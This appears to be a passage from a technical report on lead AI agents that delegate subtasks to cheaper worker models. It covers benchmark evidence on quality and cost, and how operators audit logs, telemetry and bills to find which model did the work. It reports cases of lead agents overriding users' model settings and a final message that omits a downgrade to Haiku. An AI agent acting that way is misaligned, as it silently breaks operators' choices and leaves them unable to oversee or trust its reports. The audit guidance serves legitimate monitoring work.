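A lead agent chooses the worker's model in advance, like a router, then reads the worker's report and can redo the subtask, like a cascade. But it lacks what makes those designs possible to check. It has no scorer trained for its subtasks and no threshold for the operator to set, and no one has counted its false acceptances, so there is no error rate to compare with the 4% in the example.

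It also often has less to go on than a cascade's scorer, which reads the cheap answer itself and not just the worker's summary.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well a capable model routes on judgement alone. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a choice of eight models for each of 2,919 coding tasks and varied what it knew:

| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 38.8 |
| By Sonnet, from the task alone | 41.4 |
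| By Sonnet, also told the task's category | 41.2 |
| Always Opus 4.6 | 43.8 |
| By a lookup table of the best model per category | 47.5 |
| By Sonnet, also given past results per category | 47.7 |
| With hindsight, the best model for each task | 57.0 |

Sonnet's unaided judgement was only slightly better than chance, and worse than using the strongest single model every time. Giving it past results added more than six points, but a simple table of the same results did almost as well. Zhou and colleagues conclude that routers lack information more than reasoning ability, and the table's performance supports this. A lead agent's situation is somewhat different, because it divides up the task itself and may know more about a subtask than the wording shows. Newer models may also know more about one another, but what they learn from product descriptions may not help much. Smirnova, Nasiri and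 colleagues note in *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* that the descriptions orchestrators rely on often misstate what the models can do.

### Attempts to supply the missing measurements

Zhou and colleagues built ACRouter, which uses a small trained model and fixed rules to pick a model for each task. A verifier then checks the resulting code without access to the official answer, for instance by parsing it, running it in an isolated environment and trying any tests included in the request. ACRouter stores the score, the cost and the chosen model in a memory of up to 20,000 entries, and looks up the ten most similar past tasks before its next choice.

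ACRouter scored 50.0 on the 2,919 coding tasks, the highest of any router compared, at roughly 40% of the estimated cost of always using Opus. It solved 62.5% of the agentic tasks on which the small routers failed, but in a later run GPT-5.4 alone solved 75% of them, so it makes sense for an operator to try a single stronger model before building a router.

The verifier is also the hardest part to copy outside programming. Code can be tested by running it, but there is no equivalent test for a German table cell. Translation researchers have instead built cascades that use an estimated quality score to decide when to escalate.

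In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the lead itself, a small model that decides whether to split a task, how to split it, and which of nine commercial models should do each part. The model first learned to imitate 61,201 successful examples from a stronger system. It was then trained on 2,976 harder questions, with a reward for each attempt. A correct final answer earned between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and a wrong one earned at most 0.1, so even the cheapest wrong answer earned less than any correct one.

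Over 13 benchmarks, the trained orchestrator averaged 77.0% at about $0.10 per question. The same model before training averaged 48.1% at $0.18, and the best competing system averaged about 66% at $1.21. Cui and colleagues hid the workers' names during training so that the orchestrator had to learn each worker's strengths from results. In a variant that could see the names, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, while the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. This orchestrator apparently learned to pay for workers with famous names, and a lead agent in Claude Code always chooses models by name.

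Training an orchestrator has drawbacks for an operator. Arya and Jain point out that it fixes the balance between cost and quality in advance, and that the orchestrator needs retraining when the available models change. The training may also not carry over to other work. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the orchestrator in *ToolOrchestra* for reasoning tasks and state that they haven't tested it on writing code or using the web. Some methods don't require this training. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator specifies the instructions, context, tools and model for each worker it creates. Arya and Jain's partial routing gives an ordinary lead agent measurements from past runs.

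Even the trained orchestrator has no measured error rate for its individual hand-offs. Cui and colleagues checked only the final answer against a known solution, so a worker's mistake counted only if it changed that answer. This is reasonable for a benchmark question with one answer. But in a manual with 1,000 segments, every segment is part of the result, and a single score for the whole file could hide 28 bad segments.

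## What delegation to cheaper models does to quality

In controlled tests, giving subtasks to a cheaper model has often made no measurable difference to the quality of the finished result, sometimes lowered it and occasionally raised it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can score a finished program automatically. Almost all of it concerns the whole task, so it is little help in judging the quality of any single subtask.

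### Partial routing

Arya and Jain came closest to testing an ordinary lead agent, because in one arrangement they let the lead decide what to hand off to a cheap worker. They used two benchmarks. In ViBench, an agent builds a web application from a written specification, and another agent operates the application in a browser and scores it from 0 to 100. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent completes a command-line task and succeeds if the result passes a set of prewritten tests.

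On ViBench, GLM 5.2 was the lead and MiniMax M3, which costs about a quarter as much per token, was the worker. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol led GPT-6 Luna, which costs a twentieth as much. In the "unguided" arrangement, the lead had a delegation tool but no measurements of what the worker did well. Guided leads also received advice drawn from past runs, and a setting, δ (delta), controlled how strongly that advice favored saving money. Each arrangement ran three times on ten applications and twice on 23 command-line tasks, none of which had contributed to the advice.

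| Arrangement | ViBench score | Terminal-Bench pass rate | Cost per ViBench application | Cost per Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | 54.3% | $0.83 | $1.17 |
| Lead alone, given a list of subtasks | 68.9 | 58.7% | $0.50 | $0.99 |
| Worker alone | 46.9 | 8.7% | $0.20 | $0.39 |
| Unguided delegation | 75.6 | 54.3% | $0.59 | $1.07 |
| Guided, δ = 0.10 | 65.4 | 54.3% | $0.60 | $0.98 |
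| Guided, δ = 0.40 | 72.9 | 54.3% | $0.66 | $1.08 |
| Guided, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | 60.9% | $0.67 | $1.19 |

Unguided delegation raised the ViBench score and cut the cost by 29%. On Terminal-Bench, it left the pass rate unchanged even though Luna, which could pass only 8.7% of the tasks by itself, took 76.5% of the turns. The main drawback there was that the median task took 55 minutes instead of 14.

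The ViBench gain is harder to interpret, because the unguided lead started a worker in only 10 of its 30 builds. If those ten builds account for the whole gain, they must have improved by about 16 points on average. The prompt may also have helped, since even the unguided lead was told that "verifying is how it stays correct" and instructed to check everything that came back instead of trusting the worker's report. An operator whose agent has no such instruction might not get the same result.

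At δ = 0.10, the guided lead delegated about as rarely as the unguided lead (10 hand-offs compared with 12) but scored ten points lower. On the five applications that had supplied the advice, the guided lead scored higher, 82.5 to 70.3. The advice may have suited those applications in particular. Even so, a ten-point difference on ViBench doesn't have to come from the amount of delegation.

### How the subtask profile works

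The advice comes from a profile of how well, and how cheaply, each model handles each kind of subtask:

1. The lead and the worker each complete the same tasks alone.
2. A language model labels every step with the subtask it serves, such as "backend logic", and adds a new label only when recurring work fits none of the existing ones. On ViBench it sorted 1,055 steps into nine subtasks.
3. A judge model compares the two models' work on each subtask, without their names, and scores it from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or 6 means that the work mostly functions but has a real defect.
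4. A formula turns the scores and costs into one of three instructions for each subtask: delegate, keep, or decide case by case.

The formula has three parts:

saving = 1 − worker's cost ÷ lead's cost

risk = ½ × average drop in quality + ½ × worst drop in quality

decision score = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

Each drop is the lead's score minus the worker's score on the same task, divided by ten. The lead should delegate a subtask if the decision score is at least 0.15, keep it if the score is −0.15 or lower, and use its own judgement in between.

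Backend logic, the code that handles requests on the server, cost $0.117 per application with GLM and $0.027 with MiniMax, a fractional saving of 0.77. MiniMax's work was worse by 0.24 on average and by 0.45 in the worst case, so the risk is about 0.34. With δ at 0.10, the decision score is 0.1 × 0.77 − 0.9 × 0.34 = −0.23, and the lead should keep the work. At 0.40 the score is 0.10 and the lead decides case by case, while at 0.75 it is 0.49 and the lead should delegate.

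| Subtask on ViBench | Lead's quality | Worker's quality | Saving | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.40 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 6.4 | 4.4 | 61% | Keep | Decide | Delegate |
| Backend logic | 7.1 | 5.2 | 77% | Keep | Decide | Delegate |
| Data model and database | 8.5 | 6.8 | 86% | Keep | Delegate | Delegate |
| Project scaffold | 7.6 | 6.0 | 84% | Decide | Delegate | Delegate |
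| Client-side scripting | 5.8 | 4.2 | 77% | Decide | Decide | Decide |
| Markup and styling | 7.2 | 7.2 | 91% | Decide | Delegate | Delegate |
| Environment set-up | 7.4 | 7.8 | 80% | Decide | Delegate | Delegate |

The lead always does the planning and wrapping up itself. It always uses its own judgement on client-side scripting because the scores for that subtask varied too much to trust.

Quality fell the most on verification and backend logic when the cheap model handled them. Verification is also the largest subtask, at about half of all steps, so an agent under pressure to save money has a strong reason to delegate it. When Arya and Jain repeated the judging four times, the judge's scores moved by at most 0.3 points. The scores are therefore consistent, but not necessarily accurate, because Arya and Jain didn't compare them with human ratings.

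The quality scores had little influence on the advice at δ = 0.75, the setting that performed best. Every subtask on both benchmarks saved at least 60%. Even at the maximum risk of 1, a subtask that saves 60% gets a decision score of 0.75 × 0.60 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.20, which is enough for "delegate". A drop in quality could therefore have changed the advice only by making the scores too erratic to use. In effect, the advice amounted to delegating nearly everything except planning and wrapping up.

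This makes it hard to credit the improvement to careful matching of models to subtasks. The lead also received a sensible list of subtasks, which accounted for most of the gain on Terminal-Bench. The lead passed 25 of 46 runs alone, 27 with the list but no workers, and 28 with guided delegation.

Arya and Jain also tested a second pair of models on each benchmark, running each pair once at δ = 0.75. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3.1 Pro leading DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 15 of 23 tasks, one more than Kimi alone. On ViBench, Sol leading Luna scored 88.2 at $0.30 per application, while Sol alone scored 93.4 at $0.82. Many operators would happily give up five points for that saving, but an operator who had asked for Sol and wasn't told about Luna could fairly complain.

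### Much weaker workers, with and without an instruction

Gu and Lin's *Delegent* tested two weaker models as workers: Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), and MiniCPM5, which has 2 billion and fits on a laptop. Working alone on 30 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming problems, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none.

GPT-6.1 Sol led them on 50 DeepSWE tasks. In some runs it also received a short instruction to hand off investigation and test runs but make the code changes itself. The instruction limited reports to 150 words and included a warning that they can be wrong, so the lead should check any fact its fix depended on.

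| Workers | Solved without the instruction | Cost | Solved with the instruction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 29 of 50 | 100% | 34 of 50 | 60% |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 28 of 50 | 55% | 29 of 50 | 33% |
| MiniCPM, 2 billion parameters | 22 of 50 | 51% | 30 of 50 | 34% |

The costs cover only what OpenAI charged for Sol, since the small models ran on local hardware. Paying a provider to run Qwen would raise Qwen's figure from 33% to 38%.

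Without the instruction, the 2-billion-parameter worker appeared to reduce the team's score by seven tasks. With it, the teams using either small model matched the original score of 29. On two easier sets of programming problems, the instructed teams also scored within one task of Sol working alone. Sol answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly both with and without Qwen's help.

Claude Code delegates by default, so the baseline already includes delegation. Sol started workers on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and these workers, which also ran on Sol, accounted for 53% of its cost. Delegent changed the workers' model, which makes it a good test of the switch to a cheaper model, separate from the effect of delegating.

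The instruction changed several things at once, including what to delegate, how long the reports could be and whether to keep a task list, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Keeping the code changes with the lead probably mattered most, since a model that solves none of the tasks alone is a poor choice to write the solution. The 2-billion-parameter worker still edited source files in 9 of 50 runs.

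### What fifty tasks can show

Fifty tasks is a small sample. The drop from 29 to 22 is 14 percentage points, and if the two groups of runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 33 points to a gain of 5.

Because both arrangements attempted the same tasks, a more sensitive test is possible, but its result depends on how many tasks changed in each direction. If seven went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1.6% of the time. With nine lost and two gained, the figure would be 6.5%. Gu and Lin report only the totals, so the drop is a good reason for caution with very small workers but doesn't establish how much they reduce quality.

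Scores can also tie when delegation has lowered quality. By the same rough calculation, a tie at 29 of 50 tasks is compatible with a true difference of up to 19 points in either direction. With the 694 search questions, that margin falls to about two points. Delegent is therefore strong evidence that a cheap worker does little harm to this kind of search, but much weaker evidence about long programming tasks. The pump company can't conclude from a tie on 50 tasks that Haiku would do no harm to its manual.

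Repeated runs also help because agents act differently from run to run. In the first ViBench run, over all 15 applications, Arya and Jain measured 74.3 for the lead alone and 73.3 for unguided delegation, which would suggest that delegation slightly lowers quality. Averaged over three runs, however, the lead alone scored 70.7 and unguided delegation scored 73.8.

The choice of which tasks to count can also hide a difference in quality. *Subtask-Specific Routing*, which Khalil wrote on behalf of LiteLLM, a seller of software for directing requests between models, reported the "same quality" for 46% less money. LiteLLM's router switched models from turn to turn, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to explore code, Haiku 4.5 to run tests and Opus 5 to make edits. Of the twelve tasks attempted, the comparison covered only the nine that both the router and Opus alone had solved, so it couldn't show a difference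 in success rates.

The headline saving also leaves out three of the twelve tasks. Khalil's breakdown of the routing costs adds up to $3.12 for all twelve but only $1.51 for the nine counted, so the three omitted tasks cost more than the other nine combined. Khalil does describe the experiment as small and unfinished, but routing may have gone wrong on the tasks that the saving excludes.

### Separating delegation from the cheaper model

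When a lead agent starts delegating to cheaper workers, it both splits the work and gives some of it to a weaker model. To measure these effects separately, researchers also need to test the same lead with workers as strong as itself.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, tested delegation to cheaper models on ProgramBench, 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. The lead agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the workers ran on either Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs roughly a twentieth as much. Some leads could delegate whatever they liked, while others had instructions to use workers for particular stages. The scores below are out of 100, averaged over three runs in which the lead waited for its workers, and the last two columns show differences between scores.

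| Work handed to workers | Lead alone | Sol workers | Luna workers | Effect of delegating | Effect of cheaper workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead's own choice | 52.1 | 61.8 | 57.5 | +9.7 | −4.3 |
| Planning and exploration | 57.7 | 63.4 | 60.1 | +5.7 | −3.3 |
| Implementation | 57.7 | 59.6 | 56.4 | +1.9 | −3.2 |
| Verification | 57.7 | 60.0 | 58.7 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| All three stages | 57.7 | 63.1 | 56.9 | +5.4 | −6.2 |

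In every row, delegating raised the score and using cheaper workers reduced it. When the lead chose for itself, the gain from delegating was larger than the loss from cheaper workers, so the team with cheaper workers scored 5.4 points higher than the lead alone. With stronger workers, the team would have scored another 4.3 points higher. An operator who compared only the cheaper team with the lead alone would miss this loss and conclude that the downgrade had done no harm.

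The right baseline is what would have happened without the cheaper model. The pump company's worker should have inherited Fable, so the downgrade's effect on quality is the difference between a Fable worker and a Haiku worker. If the lead would otherwise have done all the work itself, the baseline is the lead working alone.

Luna was good value for planning. The team with Luna planners cost $0.40 per task, against $0.38 for the lead alone and $1.12 for the team with Sol planners. With Luna writing the code, the team scored 1.3 points below the lead alone. That drop is barely distinguishable from noise, since Samway and colleagues put the uncertainty at 1.2 points either way for a similar comparison on the same tasks. It also didn't occur under a weaker lead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 47.1 alone and 48.2 with Luna writing the code, perhaps because Terra's advantage over Luna was smaller to begin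 with.

The lead working alone scored 52.1 without special instructions and 57.7 when told to plan, implement and verify, so part of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from better instructions.

The effect of a cheaper worker varied in other tests. In an experiment by Ruan and colleagues, an orchestrator running on Gemini 3 Flash answered 80.0% of questions correctly when its workers used the same model, but 72.1% when it could choose workers from a mixed pool of models. Adding guidance to the prompt raised the mixed pool's accuracy to 75.2%, still about five points below the all-Gemini setup, and lowered its cost from $0.70 to $0.57 per question. The all-Gemini setup cost $0.79 per question.

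By contrast, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that worker size hardly mattered when the lead agent reasoned before acting. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and web research, a small lead scored 23.0 with workers of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 with workers of 32 billion. Without that reasoning, the scores were 7.9 and 13.3. All four scores are low, so the result may not apply to a frontier lead that could make better use of a strong worker.

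### Why quality can rise

The gains most plausibly arise because a lead with workers has less to read, and models tend to perform worse with long inputs full of irrelevant material. Arya and Jain suggest this explanation for the ViBench gain but didn't test it directly.

This benefit disappears if the lead reads everything the workers read. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an engineer's account of a single programming session, describes a lead that checked on its workers by loading their full transcripts. This added tens of thousands of tokens that stayed in its context for every later turn. The lead estimated that these checks had cost more than the duplicated work of four workers, though Garg notes that nobody had measured this.

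A narrow brief can also make a hard job manageable for a weak model. "Find where the program reads its configuration" requires much less ability than "fix the configuration bug", and the lead can check the answer by opening one file. In Delegent's search tests, workers had to support their reports with quotations, and the harness looked up each one in the cited document. This gives the lead an easy way to get evidence that the source exists, though a genuine quotation can still fail to support the conclusion.

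Parallel work can help when a task is too long for one agent. In an office task that Ding and colleagues describe, Kimi K3 working alone reached its limit of 100 steps without delivering anything. With several workers reading course records at once, it finished in 67 steps, counting only the slowest worker in each group.

These benefits are small on short tasks. The website claudefa.st reports Anthropic's figures on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions that each require reading about 31 million tokens. Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers scored 86.8% at $18.53 per question, while a more expensive arrangement scored 90.8% at $40.56. On an easier subset requiring about 0.37 million tokens per question, an Anthropic employee found that adding Sonnet workers to Fable raised the cost by 60% without improving the result. These are a vendor's figures for its own models, but they include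 a result unfavorable to delegation.

Part of the extra cost comes from losing discounts on stored text. According to Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, a worker can reuse the lead's stored text at a discount only if it runs on the same model at the same effort level and starts with identical text. A worker on a cheaper model therefore has to process all of its text from scratch. If the lead waits too long for the worker, the lead's stored text can also expire, and storing it again costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price.

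### How errors spread from a subtask

Results are more mixed for office work than for programming. Ding and colleagues tested eight models on 166 office tasks, both working alone and leading workers that ran the same model. The workers weren't cheaper, so the differences show the effect of delegation without a downgrade.

| Model | Failed alone, succeeded with delegation available | Succeeded alone, failed with delegation available | Change in success rate (points) |
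|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse with delegation, and Qwen, which did better, are far too lopsided to be chance. Sonnet's loss of seven tasks could easily be noise. Sol was the lead model that gained from delegation in the tests by Samway and colleagues, so the same model can benefit from workers when rebuilding programs and suffer when preparing spreadsheets and emails.

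MiniMax solved 24 of its 26 newly successful tasks without starting a worker, presumably because the extra instructions changed its approach or because a second attempt went better. An auditor who compares an agent with and without its delegation tool therefore needs to check whether the agent used the tool.

Most of Sol's losses came from delegation. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 to errors or unchecked output that passed from one worker into later steps, and 14 of Sonnet's 22 to the same cause. In one case, Sol had to report on teaching assistants' workloads. A worker examined the data in a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. Other workers then built a spreadsheet, a Notion page and an email from that summary without going back to the data. The task failed after 41 steps, although Sol alone had completed it in 21.

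Sol both wrote the bad summary and accepted it, so this can happen without a weak worker. A cheaper worker will probably make more errors, though, and a short report leaves out details that might have exposed them. This is the same problem as false acceptance in a cascade, except that other work then builds on the wrong answer.

Better decisions about when to delegate wouldn't solve this by themselves. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a human-written plan for when to use workers and what to assign them. On the tasks where it used workers, it succeeded about as often as it did alone. The tasks it completed took roughly 13% fewer sequential steps but cost about three times as much.

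Checking can stop an error from spreading, and workers can do some of it. Of the 20 tasks that Qwen newly solved, seven succeeded because workers tested and repaired the output. But the lead still has to make sure the combined result works, and it may not check more carefully as it delegates more. When Samway and colleagues increased the number of Luna workers writing code from two to sixteen, Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% to 85%, but the lead still ran the original program only five or six times after the last report came in to see how it should behave.

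Leads can also fail to wait for the work they have delegated. In another setup, Samway and colleagues let the lead keep working while its workers ran. In the runs they inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did. When it had little guidance and its workers ran on the same model, it scored about six points lower than a lead that waited. The difference disappeared when the lead was told to collect every report first.

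But more checking doesn't always improve the result. Arya and Jain tried a longer version of their advice that told the lead to test each application's main functions in a browser. In a single run over 15 applications, the lead did this in nine builds, compared with one under the shorter advice. The scores were almost identical (87.9 and 88.1), but the cost rose from $0.60 to $0.92 per build. The extra checks may have covered functions that already worked.

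In the pump manual, Haiku's 200 segments go to the customer as finished text, so delegating them is more like delegating writing code than exploring it. Having Haiku compile a glossary from the English manual could also introduce errors, even though the lead would still write the translation. If the glossary gave the German word for "near" beside "Close", Fable could copy the mistake into the control tables among its own 800 segments. An auditor who rechecked only the segments that Haiku translated would miss it.

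## Finding out from records which model did the work

The pump company has to find out that Haiku translated 200 segments before it can recheck them or look for mistakes that spread from them. The agent's final message didn't mention Haiku. The company has other records, including its own settings and the provider's bill, but each covers only part of what happened, and they can conflict.

### What each record proves

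| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The model the operator asked for | Whether something overrode it |
| Tool call that started the worker | The model the lead asked for, if it named one | Whether the harness complied |
| Request to the provider | The model the harness asked for | Which model answered |
| Provider's response | The model name the provider returned | Whether that model really ran |
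| Worker's transcript | What the worker read, did and reported | Why the worker ran on its model |
| Label in the interface | The model the harness displays | Whether the display is correct |
| Token counts | How large each call was | Which model handled it |
| Bill | What the provider charged | Which subtask the charge was for |

The transcript is the best way to connect a model to particular segments. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the model's entries in a Claude Code transcript include the provider's request ID, and the telemetry for the same call has the same ID. An auditor can use this ID to match a translated segment to the call that produced it. The transcript format can change with any release, though, which may break a script that does this matching.

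Many monitoring tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define two fields for the model in each call:

- `gen_ai.request.model` is the exact name of the model that the software asked for. Software has to record it whenever it is available.
- `gen_ai.response.model` is the exact name of the model "actually used". The conventions only recommend recording this one.

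A monitoring system can therefore follow the conventions and still lack the more informative field. The conventions were also unfinished, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for the current version.

Claude Code can export this kind of telemetry, but only if the operator switched it on before the job. For each call, Anthropic lists the requested model, the token counts, the request ID and the worker's ID, but not the responding model. It also lists a field called `model`, which it describes in one place as the model used. In traces, this field always matches the requested model, so it doesn't separately confirm which model responded. To get the model name the provider returned, the operator has to log the raw responses or capture them on their way to the harness. Raw logs contain the whole conversation, including any confidential files the agent read.

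A Haiku charge on the bill may come from one of Claude Code's side requests, such as writing a session title, rather than from a worker. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* explains that background tasks run on Haiku under some login methods. The token and cost metrics label each request as "main", "subagent" or "auxiliary", so an auditor can separate the workers from the side requests.

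Without that label, calls are easy to misclassify. Mirin attributed calls to Explore, the built-in search worker, because each had 300 to 2,000 input tokens, read nothing from storage, and produced exactly 32 output tokens. But a search worker normally makes several tool calls and then writes a summary, so replies that are always 32 tokens long may have come from a side request instead. That could also explain why Mirin still saw some Haiku calls after moving Explore to Sonnet.

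### Reconciling the records

An auditor can check the records against each other in five steps:

1. Capture every call. Send the harness's traffic through a gateway, a server that sits between the harness and the provider, and store each request and response.
2. Link each worker to the agent that started it.
3. Work out which model each worker should have used under the settings in force that day. Compare it with the requested model, then compare the requested model with the responding one.
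4. Recompute the cost from the token counts and that day's list prices, and compare the result with the bill.
5. Flag every mismatch, and look for an innocent explanation before blaming the agent or the provider.

Claude Code makes the linking fairly easy. Anthropic lists identifiers for the session, the worker and, if another worker started that worker, the parent. If a request has a worker ID but no parent ID, the main conversation started that worker. Claude Code can also label each request as part of the main conversation, a worker or a side task, but it sends these labels to a custom gateway only if the operator turns them on.

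The gateway can itself cause a mismatch, because an operator can configure it to forward requests to another model. Claude Code can't detect this, so the log should include both the requests the gateway receives and those it forwards. Installing a gateway for an audit can also change the behavior the operator wants to observe. In a session on Fable, Explore normally runs on Opus for subscribers, but Anthropic states that it stays on Fable behind the company's own Claude apps gateway.

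An auditor comparing model names has to allow for versions. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is `gpt-4` and the responding model is `gpt-4-0613`, a dated version of the same model. A script that requires identical names would flag every such call.

The main risk in recomputing costs is pricing stored tokens at the wrong rate. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the input count should include tokens that the provider had already stored. Mirin's telemetry left them out, so calls in the main conversation showed one input token beside 50,000 or more stored ones. At November 2026 prices, 100,000 stored tokens cost $0.02 on Fable, but $0.80 at the normal input rate. Using the wrong rate would produce a forty-fold error, which could hide a change of model or make it look as if one had happened. The bill is also a better reference than Claude Code's own cost figures, which Anthropic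 calls approximations. Before version 2.1.214, those figures could count some streamed responses more than once.

In the pump manual, the worker's calls add up to 1 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Without discounts, they cost $0.15 on Haiku or $12.00 on Fable. The company's settings imply Fable for every call, so different combinations in the other records would lead the auditor to different places:

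| Model requested | Model in the response | Charge for the worker | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.15 | The tool call that started the worker |
| Fable | Haiku | $0.15 | Routing rules at the gateway and the provider |
| Fable | Fable | $0.15 | The token counts and the bill |
| Haiku | Haiku | $12.00 | The bill |
| Fable | Fable | $12.00 | Nothing, since the records agree |

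In the example, the lead requested Haiku, and the provider ran Haiku and charged for it. The recomputed cost matches the bill, at $48.15 for the whole job. A monitoring system that only checked requests against responses and costs against bills would find no problem. The downgrade shows up only in a comparison with the company's settings.

The auditor would then open the tool call to see whether the lead specified Haiku or the model setting came from another source. The worker's transcript shows which 200 segments need rechecking.

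Another model can also answer a request for Fable for an ordinary reason. Anthropic's servers sometimes retry a refused request on a different model. Claude Code can log this as a refusal event with the field `server_fallback_hop` set to true.

The cost check works well here because Fable costs eighty times as much as Haiku, but it can't distinguish between models with the same price. In the forum thread *How to force subagent to use latest model*, a member of Cursor's staff gave the standard price of both Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Sonnet 5 was discounted to $2 and $10 until the end of August 2026, so an auditor could have used the bill to tell the two models apart until then, but not afterwards.

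### Cases in which records disagreed

Most of the public evidence comes from Cursor's forum, where users report problems and staff sometimes check them against the company's logs. These accounts aren't systematic tests, so they can't show how often such mismatches happen.

*Parent agent overrides subagent model settings* describes a user who had chosen Composer 2.5 for Explore workers. The lead agent instead started workers on Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to the user, exhausted the budget. A Cursor staff member looked up the request ID and found that the servers had handled the model name correctly. The lead had named Opus in the tool call, which overrode the user's setting. Staff called this a known bug, although Cursor had told other users that it lets the lead choose models by design. The bug was apparently that the Explore setting had no effect on these workers.

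A worker's model can also change between calls. *Subagent `resume` runs an incorrect model* describes a worker that started on Composer 2 Fast but ran on the lead's model, GPT-5.4 mini, after the lead resumed it. Staff confirmed the change from the user's usage log and distinguished it from an earlier problem in which only the display was wrong. An auditor who checked only the call that started the worker would have recorded the wrong model for the work done after it resumed.

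In the thread *Sub agent ignoring model configuration in version 2.5*, a Cursor user had assigned Haiku 4.5 to a worker that handled version control. The interface showed Haiku, but the billing page showed Sonnet 4.6, which the user was running outside the worker. The user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem and that both records now showed the correct model. Nobody in the thread explained whether Sonnet had done the work or Haiku had done it and Cursor had billed it under the wrong name.

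In *Opus spawns only Opus subagents, despite different instructions*, the interface label was accurate and the tool call was misleading. A lead agent on Opus 4.6 requested workers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, but the interface showed Opus for all of them. Staff replied that the workers had run on Opus. The workers had inherited the personal Anthropic account key that the user had connected, which can't run OpenAI's or xAI's models. An auditor therefore can't settle disagreements between records by always trusting the same source.

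Summary screens can omit workers. Mirin cites a bug report in which a user ran a worker set to Haiku and then saw no Haiku calls on Claude Code's `/stats` screen.

Several of these errors substituted a more expensive model for a cheaper one (Opus for Composer, and apparently Sonnet for Haiku), perhaps because those are the errors users notice. A user of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool assigned one agent to Opus 4.6 and another to Haiku 4.5, but reported that both were running on Sonnet 4.6, the session's default. In that case the harness, rather than the lead, had moved the first agent to a cheaper model.

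### What breaks the trail

Some harnesses don't identify their workers to a gateway. In *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*, a user who ran a gateway complained that Cursor's requests arrived without conversation or worker IDs, and Cursor confirmed this. The user tried to rebuild the links by fingerprinting each prompt or output on both sides and matching the fingerprints. This worked for single conversations but was very inconsistent with workers. Cursor's event hooks, which run an operator's scripts at certain points in a session, include a conversation ID, but Cursor acknowledged that the hooks were incomplete for nested and background workers.

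The documentation for other harnesses is inconsistent. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, written for software that runs models on a company's own servers, lists parent identifiers for Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, but none for Codex, though the user in the Cursor thread believed Codex sent one. An operator can check by starting a test worker and reading the headers that reach the gateway.

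Missing links matter most with nested workers, since they can inherit Haiku from the worker that started them. An auditor needs the parent's ID to trace these workers' calls back to the lead's original choice and explain why they used Haiku.

Aliases make old records harder to interpret, because the model version that `haiku` refers to changes over time. The exact name is in the captured request but not in the tool call. Operators can also define aliases at their own gateway, and should keep a dated list of which model each one referred to.

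A model's name doesn't show the effort level it ran at. A worker's definition file can set a lower effort level than the session's, so every model field could correctly show Fable even though the worker did less reasoning than the operator expected. Claude Code includes effort in its log event for each request. An operator who relies on traces alone will miss the difference, because Anthropic doesn't list effort among the fields of a trace and the OpenTelemetry conventions had no field for it.

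Some tools start workers on the provider's side, where the operator's gateway can't record their calls. With OpenRouter's delegation tool, the gateway records the lead's request to OpenRouter but not the worker's call, which stays inside OpenRouter's systems. The operator then has only OpenRouter's activity page to identify the worker's model.

Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. If a customer reports a mistranslated valve instruction two months after the work was done, the company may still have the bill but no way to connect it to a segment. Operators can keep transcripts longer by changing the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, or export telemetry to their own system. Each clean-up can also log how many session transcripts it deleted, so operators can at least tell that some are missing.

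Asking a worker which model it is doesn't fill these gaps, because models don't reliably identify themselves. The Copilot user also named Haiku in the call that started a worker, and concluded from the worker's answer alone that it had run on Sonnet. That answer isn't good evidence that Copilot ignored the request.

Even a complete set of logs shows only which model the harness requested and which name the provider returned, not which model ran. OpenTelemetry defines the response field as the model used, but the operator's monitoring software can only copy the name it receives. Suppose the pump company bought access through a reseller that ran a cheaper model, returned the name Fable and charged Fable's price. The gateway log, the interface and the bill would all match, so the reconciliation would find nothing wrong.

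## Testing a model's identity from its behaviour

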